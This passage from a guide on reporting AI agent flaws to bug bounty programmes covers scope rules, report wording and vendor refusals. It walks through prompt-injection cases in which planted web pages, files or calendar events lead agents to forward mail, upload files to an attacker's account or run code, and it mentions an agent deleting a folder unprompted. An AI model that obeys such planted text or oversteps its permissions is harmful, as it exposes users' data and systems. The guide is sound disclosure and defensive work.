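The number of times the vendor runs the attack also matters. If the true success rate is 65% and an analyst tries the attack five times, there is about a 24% chance that it will work no more than twice and fall below the threshold. If the true rate is 40%, there is a 32% chance that it will work at least three times and appear to meet it. A finder can reduce the first risk by giving the full count and suggesting how many runs the analyst should make.

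A threshold like this makes triage easier, since staff don't have to investigate failures they may never see, but it is a poor measure of harm. If a planted page makes an assistant leak mail only 10% of the time and 1,000 people ask about that page, about 100 of them will have their mail leaked. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

The threshold also affects where a report can go. If the travel company's unnamed model provider had the same rules as OpenAI, the 22.5% failure rate in the provider's reference harness would clearly miss the threshold. The 65% figure couldn't be used instead because it also reflects the travel company's harness. The provider might also not count a reference harness as one of its agent products. The report would then probably have to go through the unpaid feedback form, even though the provider is one of the parties that could reduce the problem.

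### Should vendors exclude model behaviour?

OpenAI's main argument for excluding reports about what a model writes is that these problems have no discrete fix. An engineer can correct a missing permission check and close the report. If a model writes something it shouldn't, the remedy may be more training, which takes months of research and affects many other answers, and the same request in different words may still work. A vendor that paid for every variation could go on paying without making the model much safer. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback function records the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the problem. This helps because an outside finder often can't see which version of the model answered.

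It can also be unclear whether a failure leaves anyone worse off. A user who talks a chatbot into swearing affects only their own session. Google's older abuse rules excluded cases where an AI product does something harmful that people can already do with other tools, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer is already online. OpenAI gives a similar example in its Safety Bug Bounty.

The number of reports also matters. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge of submissions made with AI tools, many of them poor or impossible to exploit in practice. Google responded by shifting its rewards towards quality and real-world impact. This was in the Android and Chrome programmes, so it is only indirect evidence about reports of model behaviour. But almost anyone can get a strange answer from a chatbot, so a bounty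 for strange answers would probably attract even more reports.

The main opposing view, described by Piao and colleagues, is that a leak does the same harm whatever the mechanism. This fits how most vendors already treat data access. If the harm is the same, a difficult fix is a reason for the vendor to take longer, not to refuse the report.

Google's history weakens the argument about discrete fixes. Its older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the sentence that gave the Edinburgh study its title, "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", and use it to introduce a programme that paid up to $13,337 for reports of such risks. Google explained that a feature may need protections against large-scale misuse even when nobody should switch it off. So a company can run a bounty for problems that have no single fix, as long as it can judge how likely and how serious they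 are.

Judging that is harder for jailbreaks, as Google has acknowledged. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, its abuse team described plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems, partly to find ways of assessing them objectively.

Content problems are also common outside the laboratory. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. The incident figures come largely from news coverage, which favours this sort of story. The researchers conclude that vendors should have a way to receive and track these reports, though not necessarily pay bounties for them.

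Programmes have a strong case for excluding failures that affect only the user who typed the prompt, but a much weaker one when an outsider can make someone else's agent act. Several already make roughly this distinction. As early as 2023, Google accepted prompt injections that change a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker.

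Most of the rules assume an attacker, so they leave out agents that go wrong on their own, such as one that deletes a folder it had no reason to touch. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is an exception, since its category for other harmful actions doesn't require an attacker. Under other programs, a person reporting such a failure may have to show that a documented control failed, or use the channel for model issues.

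### Describe what should have been impossible

A finder can't change the rules but can choose which facts to put first. The Edinburgh counts are a reason to start with the access or action that should have been impossible, then explain how the model allowed it. Vendors that exclude "jailbreaks" rarely exclude unauthorised access to data, and the person doing triage may read only the first few lines before choosing a category.

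The tester in the travel example could easily get this wrong:

> Your assistant's model can be jailbroken. We showed it a web page with hidden instructions, and it ignored its safety rules and revealed private e-mails. The model needs better training.

This wording makes the finding look like a content issue, though none of it is exactly invented. "Jailbroken" is the wrong word, because the customer asked an ordinary question about a hotel. "Revealed" could mean that the assistant showed the tester their own mail, which would affect nobody else. The last sentence is a request for a change that the travel company can't make, because it didn't train the model. Under rules like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, an analyst could reasonably close this report and point to the address for model issues.

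The same failure fits most scopes if the tester describes it like this:

> Someone with no access to a customer's account can make the assistant send that customer's mail to an outside address. The customer only has to ask the assistant about a web page that person controls. With default settings, the assistant doesn't ask before sending. It sent the mail in 26 of 40 sessions with our own account and made-up messages.

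The second version sounds more serious because it identifies a victim and an action, but it claims only what the tests showed. Writing that an attacker can read any customer's mail would be an exaggeration, because the attacker has to wait for a customer to ask about the page and can get only the mail that the assistant can reach. Calling the failure a data breach would also be wrong, since no real customer lost anything.

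This way of writing helps only if there was some access or action to describe. Suppose the tester persuades the assistant to write an insulting hotel review that nobody else sees. That finding belongs in the feedback form, because calling it "unauthorised content generation" doesn't make it a security flaw. An analyst who notices the relabelling may also trust the tester's next report less.

Some cases are harder to place. A planted page might make the assistant recommend a fraudulent hotel, which could lose the customer money even though the agent only produced text. Google's older rules accepted injections into tools whose answers lead to decisions that directly affect victims, which could cover this case. Microsoft's exclusion for text shown only to the attacker wouldn't apply, though the flaw would still have to be rated Important or higher. 0DIN's model programme handles anything that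 affects only the output. The tester should state that the assistant took no action and that the harm depends on what the customer does next, so that the vendor responds to the actual finding. The vendor may still reply that the behaviour is intended.

If the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI, the tester can use its general terms. An engineer who had never handled an AI report would understand the second version above, because it describes who got access to what.

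### Check the legal protection before testing

Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. Finders are less likely to have this protection when they test an agent from a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI, and they have no published promise when they test a product from one of the 96 vendors without a reporting channel. In such cases it is safer to get written permission first, or to test an open-source harness on one's own machine.

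A provider's promise not to sue may not cover every kind of test. OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model issues, even though it won't pay for them. Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research into "vulnerabilities" under its policy, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. It also puts jailbreaks outside the programme and doesn't say whether the promise covers them. A finder who plans to test the model should write to the address Anthropic gives for questions about whether research is consistent with the policy.

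One company's promise also doesn't bind another. The tester in the travel example sent requests to the travel company and two model providers, and the mailbox might belong to another service. For connectors, OpenAI explicitly requires MCP tests to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. The tester would have to check each company's rules before starting, including those of the second model provider, whose model was used only for comparison.

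The tester's set-up, with its own account and made-up messages, fits the usual rules. Google told finders in its abuse rules to target only their own accounts, and Microsoft encourages them to create test accounts. If other people's data appears anyway, OpenAI requires the finder to stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

Microsoft prohibits automated tests that generate significant traffic, and Anthropic has a similar rule, but neither company specifies a numerical limit. The tester's 160 runs, spread over a few days, are unlikely to disrupt a large service. Several thousand scripted runs might disrupt it, so a finder who needs that many should ask first.

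Confidentiality rules can also make it harder to tell everyone who could fix the problem. OpenAI asks testers to keep the details private until it authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks them not to tell any third party about a vulnerability without its written permission, but lets them report similar flaws in other companies' services. A finding that involves both an integrator and its model provider could fall under either the restriction or the exception. Before sending any details to one company, the tester should therefore ask whether it objects to a separate report to the other.

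## Writing a report that reaches the right team

A company that accepts reports about agents can still send a good one to the wrong team. Whoever opens the report probably hasn't seen the agent fail, and has to decide where to send the report using only what the finder wrote. If the report doesn't say which model the agent was running or whether it had its usual settings, they have to guess or ask the finder.

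### What to include

An agent report needs the ten items in this table. Longpre and colleagues heard several of them from the developers and coordinators they consulted.

| Item | Why it affects where the report goes |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The model team can check whether a newer version still fails |
| Access route (the provider's own app, its API or another company's product) | Shows whose instructions and filters surrounded the model |
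| Harness version | Engineers can check whether a later release changed the behaviour |
| Tools and permissions | Points to the team that owns the tool, such as the one for sending mail |
| Settings changed from default | Separates a dangerous default from a risk that the deployer chose |
| Number of runs and failures | Tells the analyst how many attempts to make before giving up |
| Logs and session identifiers | The company can look up details that an outsider can't see |
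| The control that should have acted | Points to the team that maintains it |
| Who else knows | Shows whether another company may also be working on a fix |
| Planned publication date | Tells staff how soon they need to act |

People reporting a failure can easily forget to say how they accessed the model. Claude is available on Anthropic's website, through its API (the interface that other software uses to call the model) and inside other companies' products, such as Cursor. A report that "Claude deleted my files" could therefore belong with Anthropic or with Cursor.

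The harness version can change during a test. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run bounties on its platform, advises them to post a notice with a time and version number whenever they change a safeguard. A finder can check those notices against the dates of the test. If the company doesn't publish any, the finder can report the time of each run instead.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's output include how often the bad output appears. An analyst can use this rate to decide how many attempts to make. If an attack works with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

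n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The travel assistant failed in 65% of runs as shipped, so 3 runs should be enough to reproduce the failure. In the provider's reference harness it failed in 22.5% of runs, which calls for 12. Each rate comes from only 40 runs, so it is safer to use the lower ends of the intervals, 49.5% and 12.3%. The travel company would then need 5 runs and the model provider 23.

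To describe the control that should have acted, a report can follow Apple's bounty guidelines, which ask for the behaviour the finder saw, the behaviour they expected and the security or privacy mechanism that the attack bypassed. An agent can fail without any bypass, as the travel assistant did when its approval step was off. The report should then name the control that would have helped and explain why it didn't act. HackerOne suggests that companies publish statements of expected behaviour, such as that an assistant should not access other users' data. A finder who can quote one has less need to argue that the agent's behaviour was wrong.

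Any theory about the cause should come after the results and be labelled as a theory.

The last two items need a prominent place because few forms include them. Recipients and coordinators said they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a question about this. On other forms, the finder can put this information at the top of the description.

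### One form for several recipients

In Longpre and colleagues' survey of twelve reporting systems, OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. A longer form collects more of what recipients need, but security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage reporting. A short form with a large text box can hold everything in the table above if the finder knows to include it.

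Eight of the twelve systems, including those run by Anthropic and Google, have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a finder who wants to inform a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

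A group of more than 120 technology organisations has proposed a way for companies to share information about AI agent failures confidentially, with timely notice to anyone affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. When the group published the plan in August 2026, it was still inviting others to help write the guidelines.

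Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an open-source form meant to reduce this work, at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The consultation led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model they were using.

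The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. The travel assistant's failure has harmed nobody, but an attacker could use it, so the person reporting it would get the questions for vulnerabilities. Someone reporting an agent that deleted a folder on its own during a test would get the questions for hazards, so the form also covers failures that many bug bounties leave out.

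Six fields are required, and a finder can fill in up to 30. The optional ones include session identifiers, steps to reproduce the failure, failure statistics and publication plans.

At the end, the finder can download the report as JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information for software to read. A recipient's software can then extract the model's name or the severity without anyone retyping it. FLARE-AI can also convert the report into formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

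The site suggests recipients based on the finder's answers. If the finder names a model, the site selects that model's developer and suitable coordinators and incident databases, and the finder chooses which to keep. The report can go to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerabilities. Staff there review the report and, if warranted, contact other affected vendors and integrators, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

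There is little evidence yet of how well this works in practice. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that when the site launched in July 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The conference paper includes feedback from people who tried the form, but leaves measuring whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage to future research. It also leaves for later supply-chain flaws, which spread when one company fine-tunes another's model or builds on its API.

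Many agents, including the travel assistant, are built this way. If the tester named only the model, FLARE-AI would probably suggest the model provider and leave out the travel company, which could fix the problem fastest. The paper's sample report has a related problem. It lists the affected system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three access routes, so a reader has to find the right one in the free text. Anyone using the form for an agent should include the access route, harness version and permissions in the description, and add the integrator as a recipient by hand.

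Sending the same report to all recipients makes most sense when they have the same job. If one jailbreak works on ten models, ten providers can use the same description. But the travel company and its model provider have different controls, so they need different evidence.

### How report volume changes triage

Security teams have far more reports to read than they did a year ago. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, says in *Agents vs. agents* that it received over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

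At first the main problem was poor AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, ended its bug bounty in January because of them. Since the spring, more of the reports to open-source projects have been genuine, but someone still has to read them all. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

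A senior engineer at Elastic needs 30 to 60 minutes to analyze a typical report, so the company now has an AI system do the first analysis for about $2 per report. HackerOne's AI filters the reports before Elastic receives them. Elastic's system assesses each one in eight stages, and a separate AI review challenges the conclusions. If the claim looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce it on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. The system rejects about 70% of reports before trying to reproduce them, but a human makes the final decision on every report.

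When Elastic tested the system on 764 reports with known outcomes, it agreed with the company's engineers 85% of the time and disagreed on about 115 reports. That rate is less impressive if the engineers also rejected about 70% of those reports, because a program that rejected everything would then have agreed with them about 70% of the time. Agreement on new reports may be lower than 85%, because Elastic adjusted the system's rules using its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, which presumably includes the 764.

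Elastic considers the third stage of the system the most important. It covers who the realistic attacker is, what access they already have and whether the flaw gives them anything new. Many reports fail because they describe features working as designed, which is another reason to open the travel-assistant report with what the attacker gains.

Automated reproduction may miss a failure that doesn't happen on every run. The numbered steps should therefore include the suggested number of runs, so that a person or program following the steps will find it.

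An AI triage system also reads text written by strangers, so it could be vulnerable to prompt injection. If the tester pastes the hotel page's hidden instruction into the report, the system might follow it. Elastic limits the damage by running reporters' steps on a separate machine from the one that holds its HackerOne credentials. The tester can help by putting the page's text in an attachment and warning the reader what it contains. The tester should also take the test page offline afterwards, since other people's agents could read it. Apple asks reporters to attach their demonstrations instead of linking to copies on the web.

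Some companies now limit how many reports one person can send. In June, Apple introduced a cap on open reports and a 30-day cool-off period, though researchers can request a higher limit, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple may also stop processing reports for 180 days from anyone who repeatedly sends ineligible ones, such as AI-generated findings they haven't checked.

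The cap has already delayed a serious report. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Bynario, an Italian security start-up, used ChatGPT to find a macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of a computer. Bynario couldn't report the flaw because Apple had blocked its submissions. Apple contacted the company only after the *Financial Times* looked into the case.

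Where there is a cap, one complete report makes more sense than several partial ones. If three pages make the travel assistant forward mail, all three belong in the same report to the travel company. Completeness can also affect who gets paid, since Apple rewards the first complete and actionable report of an issue, even if someone else reported it earlier with less detail.

### The travel assistant in two reports

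Suppose the tester has asked both companies, and neither objects to a separate report to the other. The report to the travel company could read:

> When a customer asks your assistant about a web page, that page can make the assistant forward the customer's mail to a stranger who has no access to the account. We tested version 4.2 in your web app from 2 to 4 September, using our own account, made-up messages and default settings. The assistant could read mail, browse the web and send messages. We used the default model but couldn't see its exact version. The assistant forwarded mail in 26 of 40 fresh sessions. We expected it to ask before sending mail to an unknown address. Your approval option does this, but it is off by default. When we turned it on and declined every request, no mail was sent in 40 sessions. In the model provider's reference harness, a model of the same name forwarded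 mail in 9 of 40 sessions, so something in your harness may add to the problem. We attach numbered steps, session identifiers and the text of the page, which contains instructions aimed at AI agents. We suggest trying at least five fresh sessions. We are sending the model's provider a separate report that doesn't name your product, and we plan to publish on 6 December.

The model provider would get this:

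> Your model sometimes follows instructions in a web page it reads for a user, and sends the user's mail to an outside address. We called the model through your API from 2 to 4 September, in version 1.3 of your reference harness with default settings. We used the public model name, so you should be able to find the exact version in your logs. We added tools for reading mail, sending it and opening web pages. The user asked an ordinary question about a hotel. The model sent mail out in 9 of 40 fresh sessions (22.5%, with a 95% interval of 12.3 to 37.5%). We expected it to treat the page as information and not follow its instructions. We don't know of a documented control that failed, and we couldn't see whether a filter stopped any of the other 31 attempts. We attach numbered steps, our tool definitions, API request identifiers and the text of the page, which contains instructions aimed at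 AI agents. We suggest at least 23 runs, because a smaller number may not show the failure. We can repeat the test on a newer version. We first saw this in another company's product and have told that company. We plan to publish on 6 December.

The first report reaches whoever owns the approval setting. The second reaches the people who train the model and includes only the result from the provider's own harness. Each company also gets the identifiers it can find in its own logs. The tester leaves out the test with the second provider's model, but could mention it if the travel company replied that it would fix the problem by switching models.

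The reports also differ in the kind of fix they request. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, written for that organisation's own tests of AI systems, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it meets several conditions, including that a specific and feasible technical fix exists. It classes most problems with model behaviour as "behavioral flaws". The travel company can make such a fix by turning on approval for everyone. The provider may only be able to make the failure rarer through training, so the second report offers a repeat test rather than demanding a patch.

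The report to the provider doesn't name the travel company because the provider can investigate without the name, and every extra person who knows which product is exposed adds some risk for its customers. If the provider needs the name to find related traffic in its logs, the tester can ask the travel company for permission to share it.

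## When the vendor says the behaviour is intended

A vendor can agree with every fact in a report and still close it. The travel company might reply that its assistant works as intended, because customers gave it access to their mail and can turn on approval whenever they like. That reply may be correct, or a hurried analyst may have picked the wrong category. The wording is a first clue, because vendors use similar phrases to admit different things.

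### What the vendor admits

When a vendor calls a finding a model safety matter, and so out of scope, it is saying which team should handle it, without denying that the failure happened or did harm. The finder can respond by pointing to an effect outside the conversation, such as a file leaving the account, and to a control other than the model that would have prevented it. If a stricter network rule would solve the problem, a security team can act without waiting for a better model.

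A vendor that calls a reported behaviour "expected" agrees that the product does what the finder described, and says it was designed to. Anthropic gave this answer when it declined to change MCP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The analyst who closed the report probably can't redesign the product, so complaining about the design won't help much. It is more useful to quote a sentence from the vendor's documentation that the behaviour contradicts. If the help page says the agent can't write outside the project folder, but the agent does, either the product or the help page needs correcting.

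A threat model is a vendor's account of which attackers it tries to stop and what it assumes they can already do. When a vendor puts a finding outside its threat model, it usually accepts that the attack works but says the attacker would need too much access to begin with. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic rejected a March 2026 report about the sandbox of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because the attacker would already have to be running code on the victim's machine. To contest such a rejection, a finder has to show that the attack requires less access than the vendor assumes, or that it gives the attacker something they didn't already have.

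A vendor may also say that it has documented the risk and the user has accepted it. That means the vendor agrees that the failure is real and could hurt someone. In October 2025, Google declined to fix a flaw in which e-mails and calendar invitations could carry hidden instructions for its Gemini assistant. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google called this social engineering and left it to users to protect themselves. Social engineering normally means tricking a person, but here the model follows text that the person can't see. A finder can answer this kind of refusal by showing that users didn't know about the risk or couldn't do anything about it.

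A vendor that answers "no demonstrated impact" admits the least. It may accept that the agent behaved oddly, but not that anyone would be worse off. Vendors in the Edinburgh study gave this reason most often for excluding AI failures. It is also the easiest to answer, because new evidence can settle it. For example, a recording of test mail arriving at an outside address would be enough. If the finder can't produce anything like that, the vendor's objection is reasonable.

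### The Claude file-upload report

In October 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger found a flaw in Claude's Code Interpreter, which lets Claude run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Anthropic had recently given that code network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited it to a short list of addresses, mostly sites for downloading software. But the first address on the list was Anthropic's own API, as Rehberger explains in *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red.

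Anthropic's API stores uploaded files in whichever account the request identifies. A document with planted instructions could therefore make Claude collect the user's data and upload it to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the request through because the API's address was on the allowed list. In Rehberger's demonstration, the attack stole the user's last conversation with Claude. It worked on his first attempt, but Claude then refused it for some time before he found another version that worked.

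Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October. An hour later he got a reply that it was "explicitly out of scope as outlined in the Policy Page" because it was a model safety issue. He disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." That distinction is too simple, because AI companies' safety teams also deal with people who attack models on purpose. His better argument was that the fault was in the default network setting. He suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, a change Anthropic could make without training the model to resist planted text.

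Rehberger published his account but withheld the exact text of the attack. Anthropic then told him that data-theft flaws like this one were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed his report. It blamed a "process hiccup". Rehberger added this correction to his account on 30 October, five days after his report. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same sequence and adds that SecurityWeek had asked Anthropic whether it planned a mitigation.

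The correction settled which channel the report belonged in, but it didn't fix the flaw. In the meantime, users had only the advice in Anthropic's documentation, which already warned that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders. It told users to watch Claude and "stop it if you see it using or accessing data unexpectedly". To follow that advice, a user would have to read commands as Claude ran them and notice that an upload to Anthropic was going to the wrong account. Many users would have seen no reason to watch, because the name of the default setting suggested that their data could go only to software download sites.

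### The same flaw in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, about ten weeks after telling Rehberger that his finding was in scope. Cowork is for people who don't program. It reads, edits and creates files in a folder that the user gives it access to.

Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that Cowork had the same weakness. The researchers gave Cowork a folder of property documents, then a file that contained hidden instructions. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to another Anthropic account without ever asking for approval. Choosing a more robust model would not have removed the weakness. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a separate test the researchers got Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting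 planted text, to send out customer records by the same route.

PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the original flaw but not fixed it, and The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* also reported that the flaw was older than Cowork. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the first discovery in Claude Code, but Rehberger had found it in the chat product's Code Interpreter. Anyone citing an earlier report in an appeal should check which product it covered, since an analyst who searches the Claude Code records for this one might find nothing.

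When Anthropic announced Cowork, it warned users about prompt injection and said they could choose which folders and connectors Claude could see. Its support page advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, and noted that Anthropic also encouraged people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, where many of them presumably keep sensitive files. PromptArmor said it published its demonstration partly to show users what a suspicious action looks like.

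On 16 January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed plans to go beyond a warning by updating Cowork's virtual machine (the isolated system in which it runs code) and the way that machine interacts with the API.

According to InfoQ (2026), requests from the virtual machine now go through a proxy that checks them on the way out. The proxy accepts only the session token that belongs to that machine, so a request carrying an attacker's credentials should fail even though the address is still on the approved list. The design is very close to what Rehberger had suggested in October. It is also the best evidence that the original refusal was wrong, because Anthropic fixed the problem with a network control and didn't need a model that never follows planted text.

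### Claude Desktop Extensions

On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a finding about Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that people install in Claude's desktop app with one click. Anthropic had decided not to fix the reported behaviour. Unlike browser extensions, which run in a sandbox, these extensions run with all the privileges of the user's account.

In the demonstration, a Google Calendar event contained instructions to download and run some code. The user asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it". Claude read the event, then passed the instructions to a second extension that could run commands on the computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that 50 extensions are affected. LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System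 (CVSS), the usual scale for severity.

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users "explicitly configure and grant permissions to MCP servers they choose to run locally". A spokesperson said a victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

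The facts support part of this. Geordie AI, a company that analysed the finding, points out that Claude Desktop can't run code by default and that a user would have had to enable both the calendar connection and the command-running tool. LayerX's term "zero-click" is also an overstatement, since the user still has to ask Claude to act on the calendar. If Anthropic is right about the prompts, the victim had turned off the step that would have stopped the attack.

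But users can agree to use two tools without agreeing to let text from one control the other. Someone who installs a calendar reader and a command runner probably expects to decide which commands to run. LayerX says there is no legitimate reason to pass calendar data to a command runner without the user's consent "at minimum once". A confirmation the first time Claude connected two such tools would have been a modest request and would still have let people automate tasks from their calendars.

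Anthropic's advice also doesn't address this attack. The spokesperson recommended the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software, which helps against a malicious extension. Here, both extensions could be legitimate and well made, because the malicious part is the calendar event. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, called for a "shared responsibility" model that defines who must secure each layer of an AI tool. Without such an agreement, Anthropic could say that the user had combined the tools, while the user might assume that Anthropic had made them safe to combine.

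### Google's "Won't Fix" reply on Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a coding application built around an AI agent, on 18 November 2025. The next day the AI security company Mindgard reported that a malicious project could make the agent overwrite one of the application's global settings files. The attacker's command would then run every time the user opened Antigravity, even if they had removed and reinstalled it.

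Google closed the report on 21 November with the status "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". In the accompanying message, Google gave a different reason, "we already know about this issue", and linked to a page of known issues. The two reasons don't fit together well, since intended behaviour needs no fix, while someone might already be working on a known issue.

The two issues listed on the page were data theft through prompt injection and planted text that makes the agent run terminal commands. Google still asked people to report cases of the second if they had switched automatic execution off. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) says its attack worked with automatic execution off, because the agent changed the settings file with an editing tool and never used the terminal. A separate setting meant to stop the agent from touching files outside the project apparently had no effect either.

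Mindgard replied the same day that neither entry matched its finding, and Google reopened the report. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the entry on data theft by adding the words "or by other means". Mindgard published its account that day. Late in the day, Google wrote that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google's first impression was that the flaw wasn't severe enough for a reward.

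Mindgard also argued that this wasn't a prompt injection, because Antigravity treats a project's rules file as trusted instructions. That argument is weaker, because an outsider wrote the rules and the agent followed them, which is what most people mean by prompt injection. The failed settings were better evidence, since an analyst could check them without agreeing on a definition.

Google could still have said that the user had marked the project as trusted. But Antigravity's agent never finishes loading if the user declines, so users must trust a project to use the product. Antigravity is based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, where, according to Mindgard, people can decline and still do most of their work, so the same defence is more convincing from Microsoft. Tenable, another security company, reported in 2025 that a file's name could carry instructions to GitHub's Copilot Chat. Tenable's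 *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records the vendor's view that the "Workspace Trust" feature should mitigate this, so it is not a security issue. This is a reasonable answer if users can leave an unfamiliar folder untrusted without losing what they need, and if the feature blocks the attack.

Google responded differently to another Antigravity flaw. Pillar Security found that planted text could run code even in Secure Mode, because the mode never checked the call that the attack used. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. Both attacks began with text that misled the agent, but this one got past a named protection, which made the result much harder to call intended.

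### Testing whether the refusal is right

Four questions help separate a sound refusal from a weak one. Did the user knowingly grant the access the attacker used? Does the default setting expose people to a risk they never chose? Did a control the vendor advertises fail? Does the vendor's warning give users something they can do?

| Case | Knowingly granted? | Default exposes others? | Advertised control failed? | Warning usable? |
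|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude file upload | Access to the data, but not sending it to strangers | Yes, on plans where network access was on by default | Arguably: the filter followed its list but not its name | Hardly: users had to watch Claude work |
| Claude Cowork | Access to the folder, but not the upload | Yes | Arguably, for the same reason | Partly: users could keep sensitive files out |
| Desktop Extensions | Largely: users installed both tools | No | None shown | Partly: it covers bad extensions but not bad calendar events |
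| Antigravity (Mindgard) | No: the agent needed trust to work at all | Yes | Yes: the setting for files outside the project | No: Mindgard found no setting that helped |

The question about advertised controls matters most, because a vendor can't easily say that it intended a protection to fail. The file-upload case is less clear-cut than it looks, because Anthropic's documentation listed its own API among the approved addresses, so the company could have argued that the filter worked exactly as described. But a user who reads "Package managers only" has little reason to study the list, and a control whose name overstates its protection has a fault that the vendor can fix.

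The question about defaults matters most when no control has failed. A developer who turns off every prompt after reading a clear warning has made a choice, even if a poor one, unlike a new user who has never opened the settings. On this point, Anthropic's refusal of the LayerX report is much easier to defend than its first reply to Rehberger, although a better design could still have protected the people who had installed both tools.

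A useless warning weakens the claim that users accepted the risk, though it doesn't prove that there is a security flaw. Anyone can follow "Keep tax records out of this folder", but "Watch for suspicious actions" requires constant attention and knowledge that many users don't have. Approval prompts can fail in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. This suggests that "the user clicked yes" is weak evidence of an informed decision, although many of those approvals were surely right and the figure doesn't show how many were mistakes.

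The invented travel company would do badly on the first two questions. Few customers would think that connecting their mail gives permission to forward it to strangers, and the approval option is off by default. The company would do better on the other two, but neither answer justifies keeping that default.

The model provider would be in a stronger position, because the tester chose the tools for the reference harness and gave the model permission to send mail. If the provider calls this a model matter, the tester should accept that and appeal to the travel company instead.

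### How to appeal

The first step is to restate the impact in a reply to the same report. Opening a new one may look like a duplicate, and it could use up an allowance if the vendor caps submissions. The reply should be short and deal with the reason the vendor gave, as Mindgard's did. For the travel assistant it might read:

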